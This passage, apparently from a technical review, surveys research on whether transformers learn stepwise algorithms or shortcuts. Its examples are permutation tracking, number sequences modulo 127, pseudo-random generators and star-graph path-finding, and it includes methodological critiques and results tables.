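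They describe the patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm, and other studies support that caution. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. It found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour and that several algorithms passed the same causal test. A model may also use different methods at different sequence lengths. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that, for permutations of five objects, transformers learn a largely separate solution at each length.

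### A model trained to go step by step

A transformer can compose permutations in order if it has enough layers for the length of the sequence. In a blog post, a researcher described how hard it was to get a model to do this. The eight-layer model had to combine up to six moves, each a symmetry of a triangle. These symmetries combine in the same way as permutations of three objects.

The researcher had started with LEGO's sign flips but switched to the triangle because the models learned to count minus signs. On the triangle task, a stepwise model needs only a table of 6 × 6 = 36 results, which it can reuse at every step, whereas memorising every sequence of six moves requires $6^6$ = 46,656 entries.

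No model became stepwise when the loss covered every token from the start, including the random moves. Some models did when training began with loss on the final answer only, which left the other positions free to hold intermediate results. Once accuracy reached 100%, the researcher switched to loss on every token, and models that had become stepwise stayed that way. Training also sampled sequences in proportion to the square of their length, so long ones appeared more often. Even then, whether a model became stepwise depended on the random seed. Models that used the same weights in every layer learned the stepwise method more easily, but they also failed to learn it when the loss covered every token from the start.

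To check the result, the researcher used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers. In the successful model, the six running products first appeared at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5, though the second was weak, with a probability of 26% against a chance level of 17%. So the model computed roughly one step per layer, and the researcher suspected that it used a combined lookup table for the fifth step.

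A comparison model, trained with loss on every token throughout, showed no running products above chance before the last position. Its final answer began to appear at layer 3, too early for six sequential steps. The researcher took this as evidence of a memorised table, but combining six moves in pairs also takes three rounds. The researcher used the logit lens to search only for products that start from the first move, which would have missed intermediate results of pairing such as the product of moves 3 and 4.

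The researcher then set activations to zero. In a sequential algorithm, each running product must be computed by a certain layer and is no longer needed once the next step has used it. Erasing the activations after that layer left both models at about 100% accuracy. Erasing them at that layer ruined the stepwise model's accuracy but not the comparison model's, with partial exceptions at two positions. Setting activations to zero can damage a network just because the resulting state is unnatural, but that explanation is less likely here because the comparison model withstood the same treatment.

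These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. Their models had to handle 100 permutations, far too many to process one per layer, and got feedback on every running product. The stepwise model had more layers than moves and at first got feedback only on the answer.

### Models that track only part of the state

Some models don't find a full solution. For example, some of Zhang and Li's transformers learned to identify the right class of states (a coset) but not the exact state.

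An accuracy of 25% is only a hint that a model has narrowed the answer down to four states, so Zhang and Li tested this in other ways. On even rearrangements of four objects, the model spread its probability almost equally over the four states in the right class, differing from a uniform distribution by an average of 0.0002 bits out of a possible 2. Probes could identify the class but did little better than chance at identifying the exact state within it. In 28 runs across seven sets of moves, shuffling the earlier moves barely changed the output, except at the first few positions, where the models still tracked the exact state.

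The models may stay there partly because training examples cancel out. At position 40, each example's push towards its own member of the class largely disappeared when the researchers averaged over the class, leaving 0.8–3.3% of the total. But changing the gradients directly did not help the models track more moves exactly, so cancellation may not be the cause.

The strongest test of whether a network uses a partial state came from recurrent networks. While training on even rearrangements of five objects, these networks went through a stage where they tracked the positions of only two objects. Knowing those two positions leaves three possible arrangements, so accuracy was about one third. The errors weren't random, since on average 97% of the wrong answers still had both tracked objects in the right places.

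Zhang and Li then took two sequences, copied part of the network's internal state after 50 moves from the first into the second, and let the network continue. In four of the six networks, the copied part consisted of three directions in the space of activations. Over the next 50 moves, the predictions followed the first sequence's tracked objects 90–99.9% of the time, depending on the network. When they copied everything except that part, the predictions still followed the second sequence's objects 89–99.9% of the time.

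The other two networks needed seven directions, split into a group of three and a group of four. Copying either group alone transferred the tracked objects 16–21% of the time, while copying both transferred them more than 99% of the time. Testing one group at a time would have made both look unimportant, as with components A and B.

### An order for the tests

The steps below start with tests that need only the model's answers. Some tasks allow more direct tests, such as fitting formulas to a model's answers on random number sequences or altering a step the model has written out.

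1. **Measure accuracy by position, at several sequence lengths and model depths.** An average can hide a model that tracks only the first few moves. If a model tracks many more moves than it has layers, it isn't composing one per layer.
2. **Keep some ordered pairs of moves out of training and test on them.** *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) uses this to rule out one kind of memorisation, in which a model recalls the result of a familiar pair.
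3. **Shuffle the earlier moves and sort the wrong answers into classes.** Otherwise a partial shortcut can look like a full method with random errors.
4. **Write down what each candidate algorithm predicts for every layer before looking inside.** Choose sequences long enough for the predictions to differ. With six moves, pairing can look like a memorised table.
5. **Train probes on each layer, on random labels and on an untrained copy of the network.** The controls guard against crediting the model with work that the probe did, or with information that random weights preserve.
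6. **Patch in both directions, and patch groups of components as well as single ones.** Patching single components in one direction can miss those that work only together or have backups.
7. **Change one property of the input at a time.** For permutations, use pairs of sequences with the same parity and pairs with different parities, since a mixture blurs two patterns into one.
8. **Check that patched activations resemble natural ones.** If they don't, the patch may have activated a pathway that the model never normally uses.
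9. **Repeat the tests with other random seeds and data orders.** A single run can't show what an architecture usually learns, because the order of the data alone can decide between two algorithms.

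## Shortcuts in number sequences

Following the swaps and pairing them give the same result for every list of swaps, so researchers needed probes and patching to tell the two strategies apart. Number sequences allow a simpler test. Chen and colleagues used sequences in which each number follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a second formula gives the same results from fewer inputs. The two formulas agree on every sequence that obeys the rule but give different answers when the input numbers are random. The second formula also needs numbers from further back in the sequence, and how much further depends on the rule. This variation let the researchers study how early a shortcut has to become usable for a model to settle on it.

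### Subtracting a rule from itself

One such rule makes each number the sum of the previous three:

$$q_t = q_{t-1} + q_{t-2} + q_{t-3} \pmod{127}.$$

"Modulo 127" means that only the remainder after division by 127 counts, so every number lies between 0 and 126. The rule has order 3 because it uses three earlier numbers. It also holds one place earlier:

$$q_{t-1} = q_{t-2} + q_{t-3} + q_{t-4} \pmod{127}.$$

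Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels $q_{t-2}$ and $q_{t-3}$, which leaves

$$q_t = 2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4} \pmod{127}.$$

For the sequence 1, 2, 3, 6, 11, 20, the shortcut gives the next number as 2 × 20 − 3 = 37.

The shortcut reaches four places back, one more than the original rule. Chen and colleagues call this difference the delay, so the delay here is 1. The delay is also the number of early predictions for which there are too few earlier numbers to use the shortcut. For an order-3 rule, a shortcut with delay $d$ can first predict number $4 + d$ of the sequence.

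Another of the paper's examples has a delay of 3. The rule $q_t = 2q_{t-1} + 6q_{t-2} + 9q_{t-3}$ has the shortcut $q_t = 16q_{t-2} + 81q_{t-6}$. Starting from 1, 1, 1, the rule gives 17, 49, 209 and 865 before taking remainders. The shortcut gives 865 directly, as 16 × 49 + 81 × 1.

Delays as short as 1 are unusual. In general, we can subtract $c$ times the earlier equation from a rule with coefficients $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$:

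$$q_t = (a_1 + c)\,q_{t-1} + (a_2 - c\,a_1)\,q_{t-2} + (a_3 - c\,a_2)\,q_{t-3} - c\,a_3\,q_{t-4}.$$

If a single value of $c$ cancels two of the first three terms, only two numbers remain. For coefficients 1, 2 and 4, $c = 2$ cancels the second and third terms, giving $q_t = 3q_{t-1} - 8q_{t-4}$. Only about 2.4% of order-3 rules modulo 127 with no zero coefficient allow this.

Every rule has a shortcut if the delay is long enough. There are only finitely many triples of numbers, so the sequence eventually returns to its start, and copying the number one full cycle back takes a single input. But a cycle can contain up to 2,048,382 numbers, far more than a model sees at once. Giesbrecht (2010) gives the corresponding fact about polynomials in *Computing sparse multiples of polynomials*, and thinks finding a shortcut within a given maximum delay is probably hard in general. For order 3 and a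 modulus of 127, though, a designer can have a computer try every short delay.

These shortcuts use fewer inputs but don't reduce the number of serial steps. The model receives the correct earlier numbers, so neither formula requires it to compute an intermediate result. The original rule represents the stepwise strategy because it is the method the designer intended.

### Three outcomes

The order-3 models whose formulas Chen and colleagues examined had two layers, with four attention heads per layer. A model trained on a single rule had to learn the coefficients from examples because they never appeared in its input. Any three neighbouring numbers determine all the numbers that follow, so the roughly two million possible triples form closed cycles. The researchers cut fixed-length sequences from these cycles and assigned whole cycles to training or testing, aiming for a 70/30 split. They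 divided at most one cycle into two unbroken stretches, one for each set.

With a short delay, models kept using the shortcut and hardly learned the original rule. With a medium delay, they started with the shortcut and later switched to the rule, and with a long delay, they learned the rule without using the shortcut first.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to these outcomes. Suppose a sequence has 20 predictions and a model knows only the shortcut. If we count the predictions that it can't make as wrong, it scores as follows:

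| Delay | First number the shortcut can give | Predictions missed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5th | 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 7th | 3 | 85% |
| 9 | 13th | 9 | 55% |
| 13 | 17th | 13 | 35% |

Plotting accuracy separately for each position shows that the model, which scores 95% overall, is always right from the fifth number on but at chance on the fourth, where a blind guess is right once in 127 tries. The overall score alone could be mistaken for near mastery of the rule with occasional slips.

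### Why early predictions get neglected

Training minimises the sum of the losses on all predictions in a sequence of $N$ numbers:

$$L = -\sum_{t=4}^{N} \log p(q_t).$$

Blind guessing gives a loss of $\ln 127 \approx 4.84$ per prediction, or about 97 for 20 predictions. A perfectly learned shortcut with delay 1 removes 95% of this loss. The remaining 5% comes from the first prediction, so only that prediction still trains the model on the original rule. Once the other 19 answers are right, they contribute almost no gradient, much as Musat and colleagues found for tokens that a memorised pair already predicts.

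With a delay of 9, the shortcut removes 55% of the loss, and nine predictions per sequence keep pushing the model towards the original rule. With a delay of 13, the shortcut removes only 35% of the loss, while the original rule would remove all of it.

This explains the two extremes. The middle case also depends on the shortcut being easier to learn, which is plausible because the shortcut combines fewer numbers. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) studies a related task, finding whether a few chosen bits contain an odd or even number of ones, and reports that the number of training steps needed grows steeply with the number of bits combined.

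Chen and colleagues took a rule with a delay-1 shortcut and multiplied the loss on the first prediction by 40. The model now followed the original rule at every position tested. This is better evidence for the role of the loss than a comparison between rules, because the rule and its shortcut stayed the same, whereas separate rules differ in more than their delays.

The remedy's drawback is that the other predictions now count for less. In a sequence with 20 predictions, the first one's share of the total weight rises from 5% to 68%, while each of the others drops from 5% to 1.7%. The designer also has to know which position the shortcut can't handle. That is easy to work out for a number sequence with a known rule, but much harder for a task whose shortcuts nobody has listed.

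### Finding the formula with random numbers

Accuracy by position shows where a model fails, but not which formula it used to get a correct answer. After 2, 3, 6, 11, both formulas for the sum-of-three rule give 20. To tell the formulas apart, Chen and colleagues replaced the sequence with independent random numbers. If the last four numbers are 5, 90, 14 and 62, the original rule gives 90 + 14 + 62 = 166, which is 39 modulo 127, while the shortcut gives 2 × 62 − 5 = 119.

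The researchers didn't need to guess the formula in advance. For each position, they first noted which earlier numbers received substantial attention and added the three most recent ones. Attention served only to produce candidates, since a model can attend to a number without using it. They then collected the model's predictions on many random inputs and looked for coefficients $\beta_d$ that satisfy

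$$\hat q_{t+1} = \sum_{d \in D_t} \beta_d\, q_{t-d} \pmod{127},$$

where $\hat q_{t+1}$ is the model's prediction and $D_t$ is the set of candidate distances. If no formula matched every prediction, they used a method called RANSAC to search for the one that fitted best.

They measured the quality of the fit as the share of random inputs on which the formula and the model give the same answer:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of inputs where the formula matches the model}}{\text{number of inputs}}.$$

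An unrelated formula would match about 0.8% of the time. High agreement can't come from relationships between the numbers, because random numbers have none. But the test assumes that the model uses the same method on random numbers as on proper sequences, which training never required. The test also detects only weighted sums, so a model that used another method would show a poor fit.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to four order-3 models:

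| Delay | Weight on first prediction | Recovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Original rule at the earliest positions, then the shortcut |
| 1 | 40 | Original rule throughout |
| 9 | 1 | Original rule for longer, then the shortcut |
| 13 | 1 | Original rule throughout |

The first row is surprising because models with a short delay had hardly learned the original rule. The two findings may be compatible, since a best-fitting formula doesn't have to match every prediction. The model could lean towards the rule at the start of a sequence and still get many answers wrong.

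### The trouble with delay 9

The study gives two accounts of what happens at a delay of 9. The main text groups this delay with the long ones, where models learn the original rule directly. The appendix calls it intermediate and reports that the model switches to the shortcut at later positions.

Accuracy curves might not reveal such a switch, because both formulas are correct from the 13th number on. A model could learn the rule without a visible shortcut phase and still use the shortcut late in the sequence. In that case, "learned the rule directly" would accurately describe only the early positions. The appendix tests a finished model, so its results can't show when the shortcut appeared. Repeating the random-number test on copies saved at different points in training would show this.

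The delay-13 result is also less informative than it looks, because Chen and colleagues don't state how long their order-3 sequences were. The shortcut first works at the 17th number, and some of their tests with order-2 rules used 16 numbers. If the order-3 sequences were no longer than that, the original rule was the only formula the model could have used.

The study also tested very few rules at each delay and recovered formulas from one model per setting. Rules with different delays have different coefficients, and their shortcuts use numbers at different distances, either of which could affect how easily a model learns them. The results support a general trend from shortcut to rule as the delay grows, but they can't establish the delays at which the outcome changes.

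### Sequences with missing numbers

Hiding some of the numbers turns the sequence into a multi-step task of the usual kind. Suppose each number is the sum of the previous two, and the model has to predict $q_9$ without seeing $q_8$. It could first work out $q_8 = q_7 + q_6$ and then add $q_7$. Or it could combine the two steps into one:

$$q_9 = q_8 + q_7 = (q_7 + q_6) + q_7 = 2q_7 + q_6.$$

If the two most recent numbers are both missing, the same substitution gives $q_t = 3q_{t-3} + 2q_{t-4}$.

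Chen and colleagues trained models on sequences with random gaps, then ran the random-number test with the gaps kept in place. They recovered a different formula for each of three gap patterns, and none was the original formula. Agreement ranged from 90.0% to 98.8%. The model evidently changes which numbers it uses, and how it weights them, depending on which ones are available.

They conclude that transformers can learn several equivalent formulas and select among them. This describes how the output depends on the input, but not how the network computes it. A model that internally computes $q_8$ and then applies the original rule would also output $2q_7 + q_6$, on random numbers as well as on proper sequences. Distinguishing this latent step from a direct formula would require probing for $q_8$, then patching to check that the model uses it.

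Training with masked numbers can change a model's method even when no numbers are masked. In another experiment, a tag before each number told the model which of two order-2 rules to apply. One rule added the previous two numbers, and the other used coefficients 2 and 3. The researchers randomised all the numbers and checked whether the model still applied the tagged rule to the last two. Four models trained without masking always did, as did two of the four trained with 10% masking. The other two followed the addition rule in only 29% and 59% of cases. Their answers under that rule apparently depended on older numbers too, which would help when the latest ones are masked.

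### Longer rules and mixed rules

Shortcuts seem to matter more as the task gets harder. With order-4 rules, which use four earlier numbers, models did well on new sequences only if they learned a shortcut with two inputs. Four such models learned formulas like $q_t = 2q_{t-1} - q_{t-5}$ and $q_t = 7q_{t-2} + 24q_{t-5}$. Their formulas all have a delay of 1, so none can produce the first prediction.

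For the rule with coefficients 1, 2, 3 and 6, subtracting twice the earlier equation gives a shortcut with three inputs:

$$q_t = 3q_{t-1} - q_{t-3} - 12q_{t-5}.$$

This shortcut also has a delay of 1, but the models still fitted the training data and failed on test sequences, whether they had six layers instead of two or were four times as wide. For two other order-4 rules, which don't have even a three-input shortcut at that delay, the wide model failed to fit the training data. Combining three numbers can't be the whole problem, since models learned order-3 rules with long delays. An order-4 rule also has 127 times as many possible starting points as an order-3 rule.

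Mixing two order-3 rules had a similar effect. Each sequence followed one of the rules, and the model had to infer which. In four pairs where one rule had a delay-1 shortcut, models reached about 95% accuracy overall. They were accurate at later positions but failed at the first prediction, where the shortcut didn't yet apply. In two pairs where both rules had longer delays, no model generalised, even at up to four times the width. A short-delay shortcut may therefore let a model predict most positions correctly in a task that it otherwise fails to learn.

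Chen and colleagues also let the order-3 rule change from one number to the next, with tags marking the changes. A shortcut derived from a single rule then generally fails, because the equations being subtracted no longer match. All three models tested stayed near chance. This is consistent with models relying on shortcuts, though switching between order-3 rules may be hard for other reasons.

### Pseudo-random numbers

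Accuracy by position also revealed shortcuts in an earlier study of a different kind of sequence. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on the output of linear congruential generators, a simple way for computers to produce numbers that look random. Each number depends only on the one before:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + c \pmod m.$$

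The values of $a$ and $c$ change from sequence to sequence, so the model has to work them out as it reads.

For a model with one layer and one attention head, trained with $m = 2048$, accuracy rose in steps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. These steps come from a weakness of the generator. For example, with $a = 5$, $c = 3$, $m = 16$ and a start of 1, the generator produces 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14. The remainders after dividing by 4 are 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, so the last two binary digits repeat every four places. The last three repeat every eight, and each further digit doubles the period.

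A model that can look back $2^k$ places can therefore copy the last $k$ binary digits without the values of $a$ or $c$. Copying is a partial shortcut, because it doesn't give the higher digits. Tao and colleagues found that the model attended most strongly to the positions $2^k$ places back. When they blocked all but the strongest connection, the model still copied the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones, which it had computed using weaker connections to other positions.

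Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, saw similar steps at powers of two with generators that scramble each number before output. They did not work out which patterns the models used there.

A second shortcut appeared during training. Some sequences repeated within the model's input, so the model could predict the next number by copying the one from a cycle earlier. Every rule in Chen and colleagues' study allows this one-input shortcut in principle, but here some cycles were short enough for the model to use it. Models learned to predict these repeating sequences first. They later learned to predict sequences whose cycles were too long to repeat within the input, and at that point they also began to succeed on generators not used in training.

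Tao and colleagues then trained six-layer models on either short cycles or long cycles alone. The model trained on short cycles never learned to predict new generators, but the one trained on long cycles did. The long lag between success on the training data and success on new generators also disappeared with long cycles.

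## Guessing and planning in path-finding

In path-finding puzzles, a model has to work out intermediate results that the input doesn't show, whereas a model that continues a number sequence can usually read every number it needs. The standard example is the star graph, in which several arms of equal length leave a start node and a target lies at the end of one of them. The model has to name the first node on the way to the target. It can guess among the start's neighbours or trace the arm that leads to the target. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether ordinary training can take a model from guessing to tracing.

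### Finding the right arm

Suppose the start is node 5 and the arms are 5–2–8–1, 5–7–4–9 and 5–3–6–0. The model receives the links in random order, then the start and the target:

8 1, 5 7, 3 6, 4 9, 5 2, 6 0, 7 4, 5 3, 2 8; from 5 to 9

The answer is 7. One way to find it is to follow all three arms outwards and see which one ends at 9. Working backwards is easier, because it involves no choices: 9 is linked to 4, 4 to 7, and 7 to the start.

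The partial shortcut is to name any neighbour of the start. Node 5 is linked to 7, 2 and 3, so this is right one time in three, compared with one time in nine for choosing at random from all the other nodes. With $k$ arms, the accuracy is $1/k$. Because the arms have the same length and the node numbers are random, a model can reliably beat $1/k$ on new graphs only by using information further along the arms.

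An arm of two links would not test planning. In 5–7–9, where 5 is the start and 9 is the target, 7 is next to both, so a model can find 9 in the list of links and output its partner. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) therefore start at three links in *The Depth Ceiling*. They count a three-link arm as three planning steps, although a model that knows the arm length needs only two lookups to get from the target back to the node next to the start. Other studies measure an arm by its number of nodes, including the start, so their "length 5" is four links.

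### Copying the next node

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced the task in a slightly different form, in which models had to write out the whole path, here 5 7 4 9. In standard next-token training, a model sees the correct path so far each time it predicts the next node. To predict 4, it can look up the link that starts with 7, the node it was just shown. Only predicting 7 requires knowing which arm leads to the target.

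Bachmann and Nagarajan call this copying shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer. The shortcut gives the right node during training, when the first step is always correct. At test time the model has to choose the first step itself, so it guesses and follows whichever arm it picked.

The models fitted up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly but scored only about $1/k$ on new graphs of the same shape. This held for a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a different type of network. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour as the first step, most models followed that arm to its end almost 100% of the time. This shows the models could follow links, but it doesn't rule out planning, since even a good planner has no correct way to continue from a wrong first step. Accuracy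 on the first node alone was also about $1/k$, which is stronger evidence against planning.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that one node is so hard to learn because, once copying is enough to predict the other nodes, the model has to discover the whole backward search from a single answer. If each of four lookups could be any of ten operations, there would be 10,000 combinations, and only one would beat guessing, so training would have no partial success to build on. This argument treats learning as a search through separate programs, which may not describe gradual changes to a network's weights. But parity gives another reason to expect difficulty. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) notes that other researchers have shown how to write parity as a star-graph problem with only the first node as its answer, and that transformers often fail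 to learn parity.

The results of two changes to the training supported Bachmann and Nagarajan's account. When models had to write the path backwards, they could find each node from the previous one with a single lookup, and even models trained from scratch could learn the task. In "teacherless" training, dummy symbols replaced the path that the model would normally see, so it could not copy from that path. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but some solved the easier graphs, learning the nodes nearest the target first.

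### Easier versions of the same problem

Frydenlund agrees that copying absorbs most of the training signal. On an arm of four links, the path has five nodes. The question already gives the start and the target, and the model can copy two of the other three, which leaves one node per example to teach it to search. He confirmed the failure with 100 million examples, none of them repeated, on graphs as small as two arms of four links. He then found several changes that let ordinary left-to-right transformers learn the task:

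| Change during training | Why it might help |
|---|---|
| Hide or replace some nodes of the path shown to the model | The model has to look across several links |
| Make it predict all the remaining nodes at each step, in order of distance | The same |
| Train on arms that branch, then test on ordinary stars | Each branch poses a smaller choice of the same kind |
| Put the target anywhere along its arm | Some targets are only a few links away |
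| Mix arms of different lengths | The same |

The last two changes leave the copying shortcut fully available, so copying can't be the only cause of the failure. Frydenlund attributes the failure to the lack of easier versions of the problem within the original task. When every target is four links away, training doesn't reward a model for being able to trace two. All the changes in the table add such intermediate problems, though none kept working as the graphs grew.

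Another of his experiments suggests that choosing between arms isn't the difficulty. Models had to match the first node of every arm with its last node before answering. This requires no choice, since they must trace every arm, yet they learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. The models could list the first nodes in the right order but couldn't identify where each arm ended.

His positive results are fragile too. Moving the target along its arm worked on small graphs with fresh data, but it worked in only 3 of 20 runs under settings closer to the original ones, with a fixed set of examples and more possible node numbers.

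In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on graphs with two arms of four links. Standard models stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the number of training examples, while models also trained to predict the node after next reached 100% with 500,000 examples. In a simplified two-layer model, the extra prediction gave the first layer its own training signal to attend to the target, so the second layer could then find the node that leads to it.

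Blocking the copying shortcut explains only part of the extra prediction's benefit. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every intermediate node, so the previous node never determines the next. Standard training began to work on these trees, but the extra prediction still helped in most settings, especially with little data or small models.

### Search at mixed depths

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) had already shown much deeper search. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer to name the next node on the way to a goal in graphs of up to 41 nodes. They divided the training data equally among goals at each distance from 1 to 20 links, and added extra nodes and links so that simple clues, such as a node's number of links, would not reveal the answer. The model was nearly perfect at every distance.

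Most goals in random graphs are only one or two links away, and a model trained on these graphs remained poor at reaching goals five links away. A model trained on distances of up to 12 links succeeded at 13 and 14 but not at longer distances.

A six-layer model that searches 20 links deep cannot be following just one link per layer. Saparov and colleagues traced which attention operations mattered for each answer and found that the model merged paths in parallel. In the star above, the model first stores at node 9 that it connects to 4, and at the same time stores at node 4 that it connects to 7. It can then copy the information at node 4 to node 9, which links 9 to 7. The distance covered can double with each layer, as it does when pairing swaps in the cups puzzle. This deep search therefore uses an exact shortcut rather than a long series of latent steps.

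For eight-layer models, the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew, and larger models did no better. Letting models write out a search step by step didn't solve the problem either.

Xu and colleagues regard the mixed distances as a hidden curriculum, in which a model first learns short searches and then extends them. Frydenlund explains the success similarly. But the model also had 883 million examples and could attend to the whole input, whereas a language model's attention reaches only earlier positions. Frydenlund found that this restriction accounts for part of the difficulty. When the links of each arm appeared in order, his models learned some of the smaller stars without any other help. Isolating the effect of the curriculum would require a comparison that varied only the mix of distances.

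### Three steps, then failure

In an April 2026 study, Xu and colleagues tested what models can discover without such help. They trained each model on one number of arms and one arm length, and asked only for the first node. Because the model has no path to copy, this setup separately tests the second half of Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument, that the first node is too hard to learn from the loss on that node alone.

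Their small model had eight layers, one attention head per layer and 1.6 million parameters. It trained for 500 passes through 100,000 graphs. To compare stars with different numbers of arms, they rescaled accuracy into a skill score,

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k},$$

which is 0 for guessing among the neighbours and 1 for a perfect score.

The model reached a skill of 1.00 on stars with two to five arms of three links each. With four links per arm, its skill was about zero or lower for every number of arms. Doubling or quadrupling the layers didn't help, nor did using up to eight attention heads or four times the width. Some of the larger versions failed on three-link stars that the original had solved.

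During training, the model first learned to name any neighbour of the start node, which brought its accuracy on new graphs to $1/k$. With three-link arms, accuracy then jumped to almost 100%. With four-link arms, it stayed at $1/k$ while the training loss kept falling, because the model was memorising the training graphs.

With ten arms, the model failed differently. It didn't complete even the first stage, and on three-link arms its accuracy was about 6%, below the 10% it would get by guessing among the neighbours. Xu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, but none of their larger versions solved the task either, so the training may be the cause.

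They also measured what share of the last position's attention to links went to links on the correct arm. In failed models, the share was about $1/k$, as if they attended to all arms equally. In successful models with three or more arms, it was clearly higher, and in the attention maps for four and five arms, attention moved from the target back towards the start over successive layers. This suggests backward tracing. However, with only three links, eight layers are enough for either tracing or merging paths, and the measure covers only the last position, so it could miss merging elsewhere. Activation patching would be a stronger test.

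The result conflicts less with the 2024 findings than it first appears. Xu and colleagues point out that Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't examine such short arms. Both studies tested arms of four links, and small models trained from scratch failed at that length in both.

### Fine-tuned and prompted language models

Large pretrained models did slightly better. Each model was trained separately on stars with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms, and the table lists the kinds of star on which it scored at least 0.93.

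| Model | Training graphs | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links | 6 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 2–5 arms | None | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | All | None | – | – |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10,000 | All | All except 2 arms | None | – |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2,000 | All | All | None | – |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2,000 | All | All | 4 and 5 arms | None |
| GPT-4o | 100 | All | All | All except 4 arms | None |

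Pretrained models handled ten arms easily, but even the best did not succeed beyond five links. Xu and colleagues conclude that scale helps with breadth more than depth. Results at five links were uneven, however. Qwen 3 32B solved stars with four and five arms but failed on smaller ones with two and three. Each kind of star has only one score, and in other tasks the random seed alone can decide whether a run succeeds. More runs might turn some of the failures at five links into successes, or even produce a success at six.

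The large models also probably did not discover their method during this training. GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) was already above chance at four links before any fine-tuning, and it then needed only 100 examples to become nearly perfect. Training seems more likely to have strengthened or extended something the model had learned earlier, possibly from problems of many different lengths.

The newest model in the study was the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, which the researchers could prompt but not fine-tune. They turned off its separate reasoning so that it had to answer directly. Its average skill fell gradually:

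| Prompt | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links | 6 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No solved examples | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Three solved examples | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 stayed detectably above chance at seven links and failed at eight. Xu and colleagues put its limit without examples at five links. That limit is partly due to their strict test, which requires a clear result from 100 questions on at least one kind of star. At six links, the five scores add up to about 207 right answers out of 500, whereas guessing would give about 138, so the model could sometimes find the answer at that length without examples.

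Xu and colleagues treat seven as a lower bound on what GPT-5.4 might discover if they could fine-tune it. But three examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so the figure measures what the model could already do. It may not hold for models released after March 2026.

### Going further than the training

All the fine-tuned models except Qwen 2.5 7B could handle longer arms than those they had trained on. Qwen 3 32B, trained only on arms of five links, stayed above chance on arms of up to eight, although it learned nothing when trained directly on six. The paper also gives eight as the overall limit for transfer, but its results section reports that GPT-4o, trained on five links, stayed above chance on arms four links longer, which would make the limit nine.

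On longer arms, 95% of the wrong answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on three links, were nodes on the correct arm other than the first. A model that always goes back two links from the target would make this mistake. The models trained on four or five links can't have learned only a fixed count, because they were also nearly perfect on shorter arms. They must somehow detect when they have reached a neighbour of the start.

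Writing out the steps removed most of the difficulty. When Xu and colleagues trained the large open models to list the nodes from the target back to the answer, the models learned to solve stars with arms of 20 links within about 20 training updates. The small transformer also solved most stars this way, though it failed completely on a few with five or ten arms.

The researchers then trained the small model to answer without the written steps by removing them one at a time, starting from the target's end. With two arms, the model learned to answer directly at a depth of six links, twice what it had reached with answer-only training. With three or more arms, it still got no further than three links.

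Some models find the backward order without being taught it. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, studied diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and can fill it in in any order. These models filled in the path backwards from the target, so each new node took one lookup. They needed far fewer examples than left-to-right transformers. When they had to fill in eight nodes of a 20-node path at once, accuracy on the middle nodes fell to about 4%. Like the models that wrote out their steps, they relied on having each result written out before computing the next.

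### Discovering a strategy or carrying it out

Xu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is discovering a strategy, not executing it. The small model's results support this well, at least for two arms, because the same network that failed at four links could answer at six after a different kind of training. Qwen 3 32B's transfer from five links to eight also supports this conclusion. Success with written steps is weaker evidence because reading back each result is easier than keeping it inside the network.

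Execution has limits too, since transfer fades with distance. And the point at which discovery fails depends heavily on how a model trains, as results for a single arm length of four links show:

| Study | Year | Training examples | Scored during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and Nagarajan | 2024 | 200,000, repeated | Path | Guessing |
| Frydenlund, unmodified task | 2025 | 100 million, all new | Path | Guessing |
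| Xu and colleagues, small model | 2026 | 100,000, repeated | First node | Guessing |
| Huang and colleagues | 2026 | 500,000 | Path, looking one node further ahead | Solved with two arms |
| Trainin and colleagues | 2026 | Up to 50 million, all new | Path and list of links | Solved |

Trainin and colleagues used an ordinary left-to-right transformer with about 21 million parameters. Unusually, it also had to predict the randomly ordered links in the question. Without that requirement, the same number of examples wasn't enough. They don't know why it helps, but suggest that it forces the model to represent the structure of the graph.

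Accuracy on the full path rose in two jumps separated by a long plateau. The first jump came when the diffusion models solved the task, and Trainin and colleagues take this as the point when both kinds of model had learned single links. The number of examples needed grew steeply with the size of the graph, and graphs with two arms of nine links remained unsolved after 50 million examples. A data requirement that rises quickly with depth fits this evidence better than a fixed limit of three links. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the limits they found, though they doubt it would be enough by itself.

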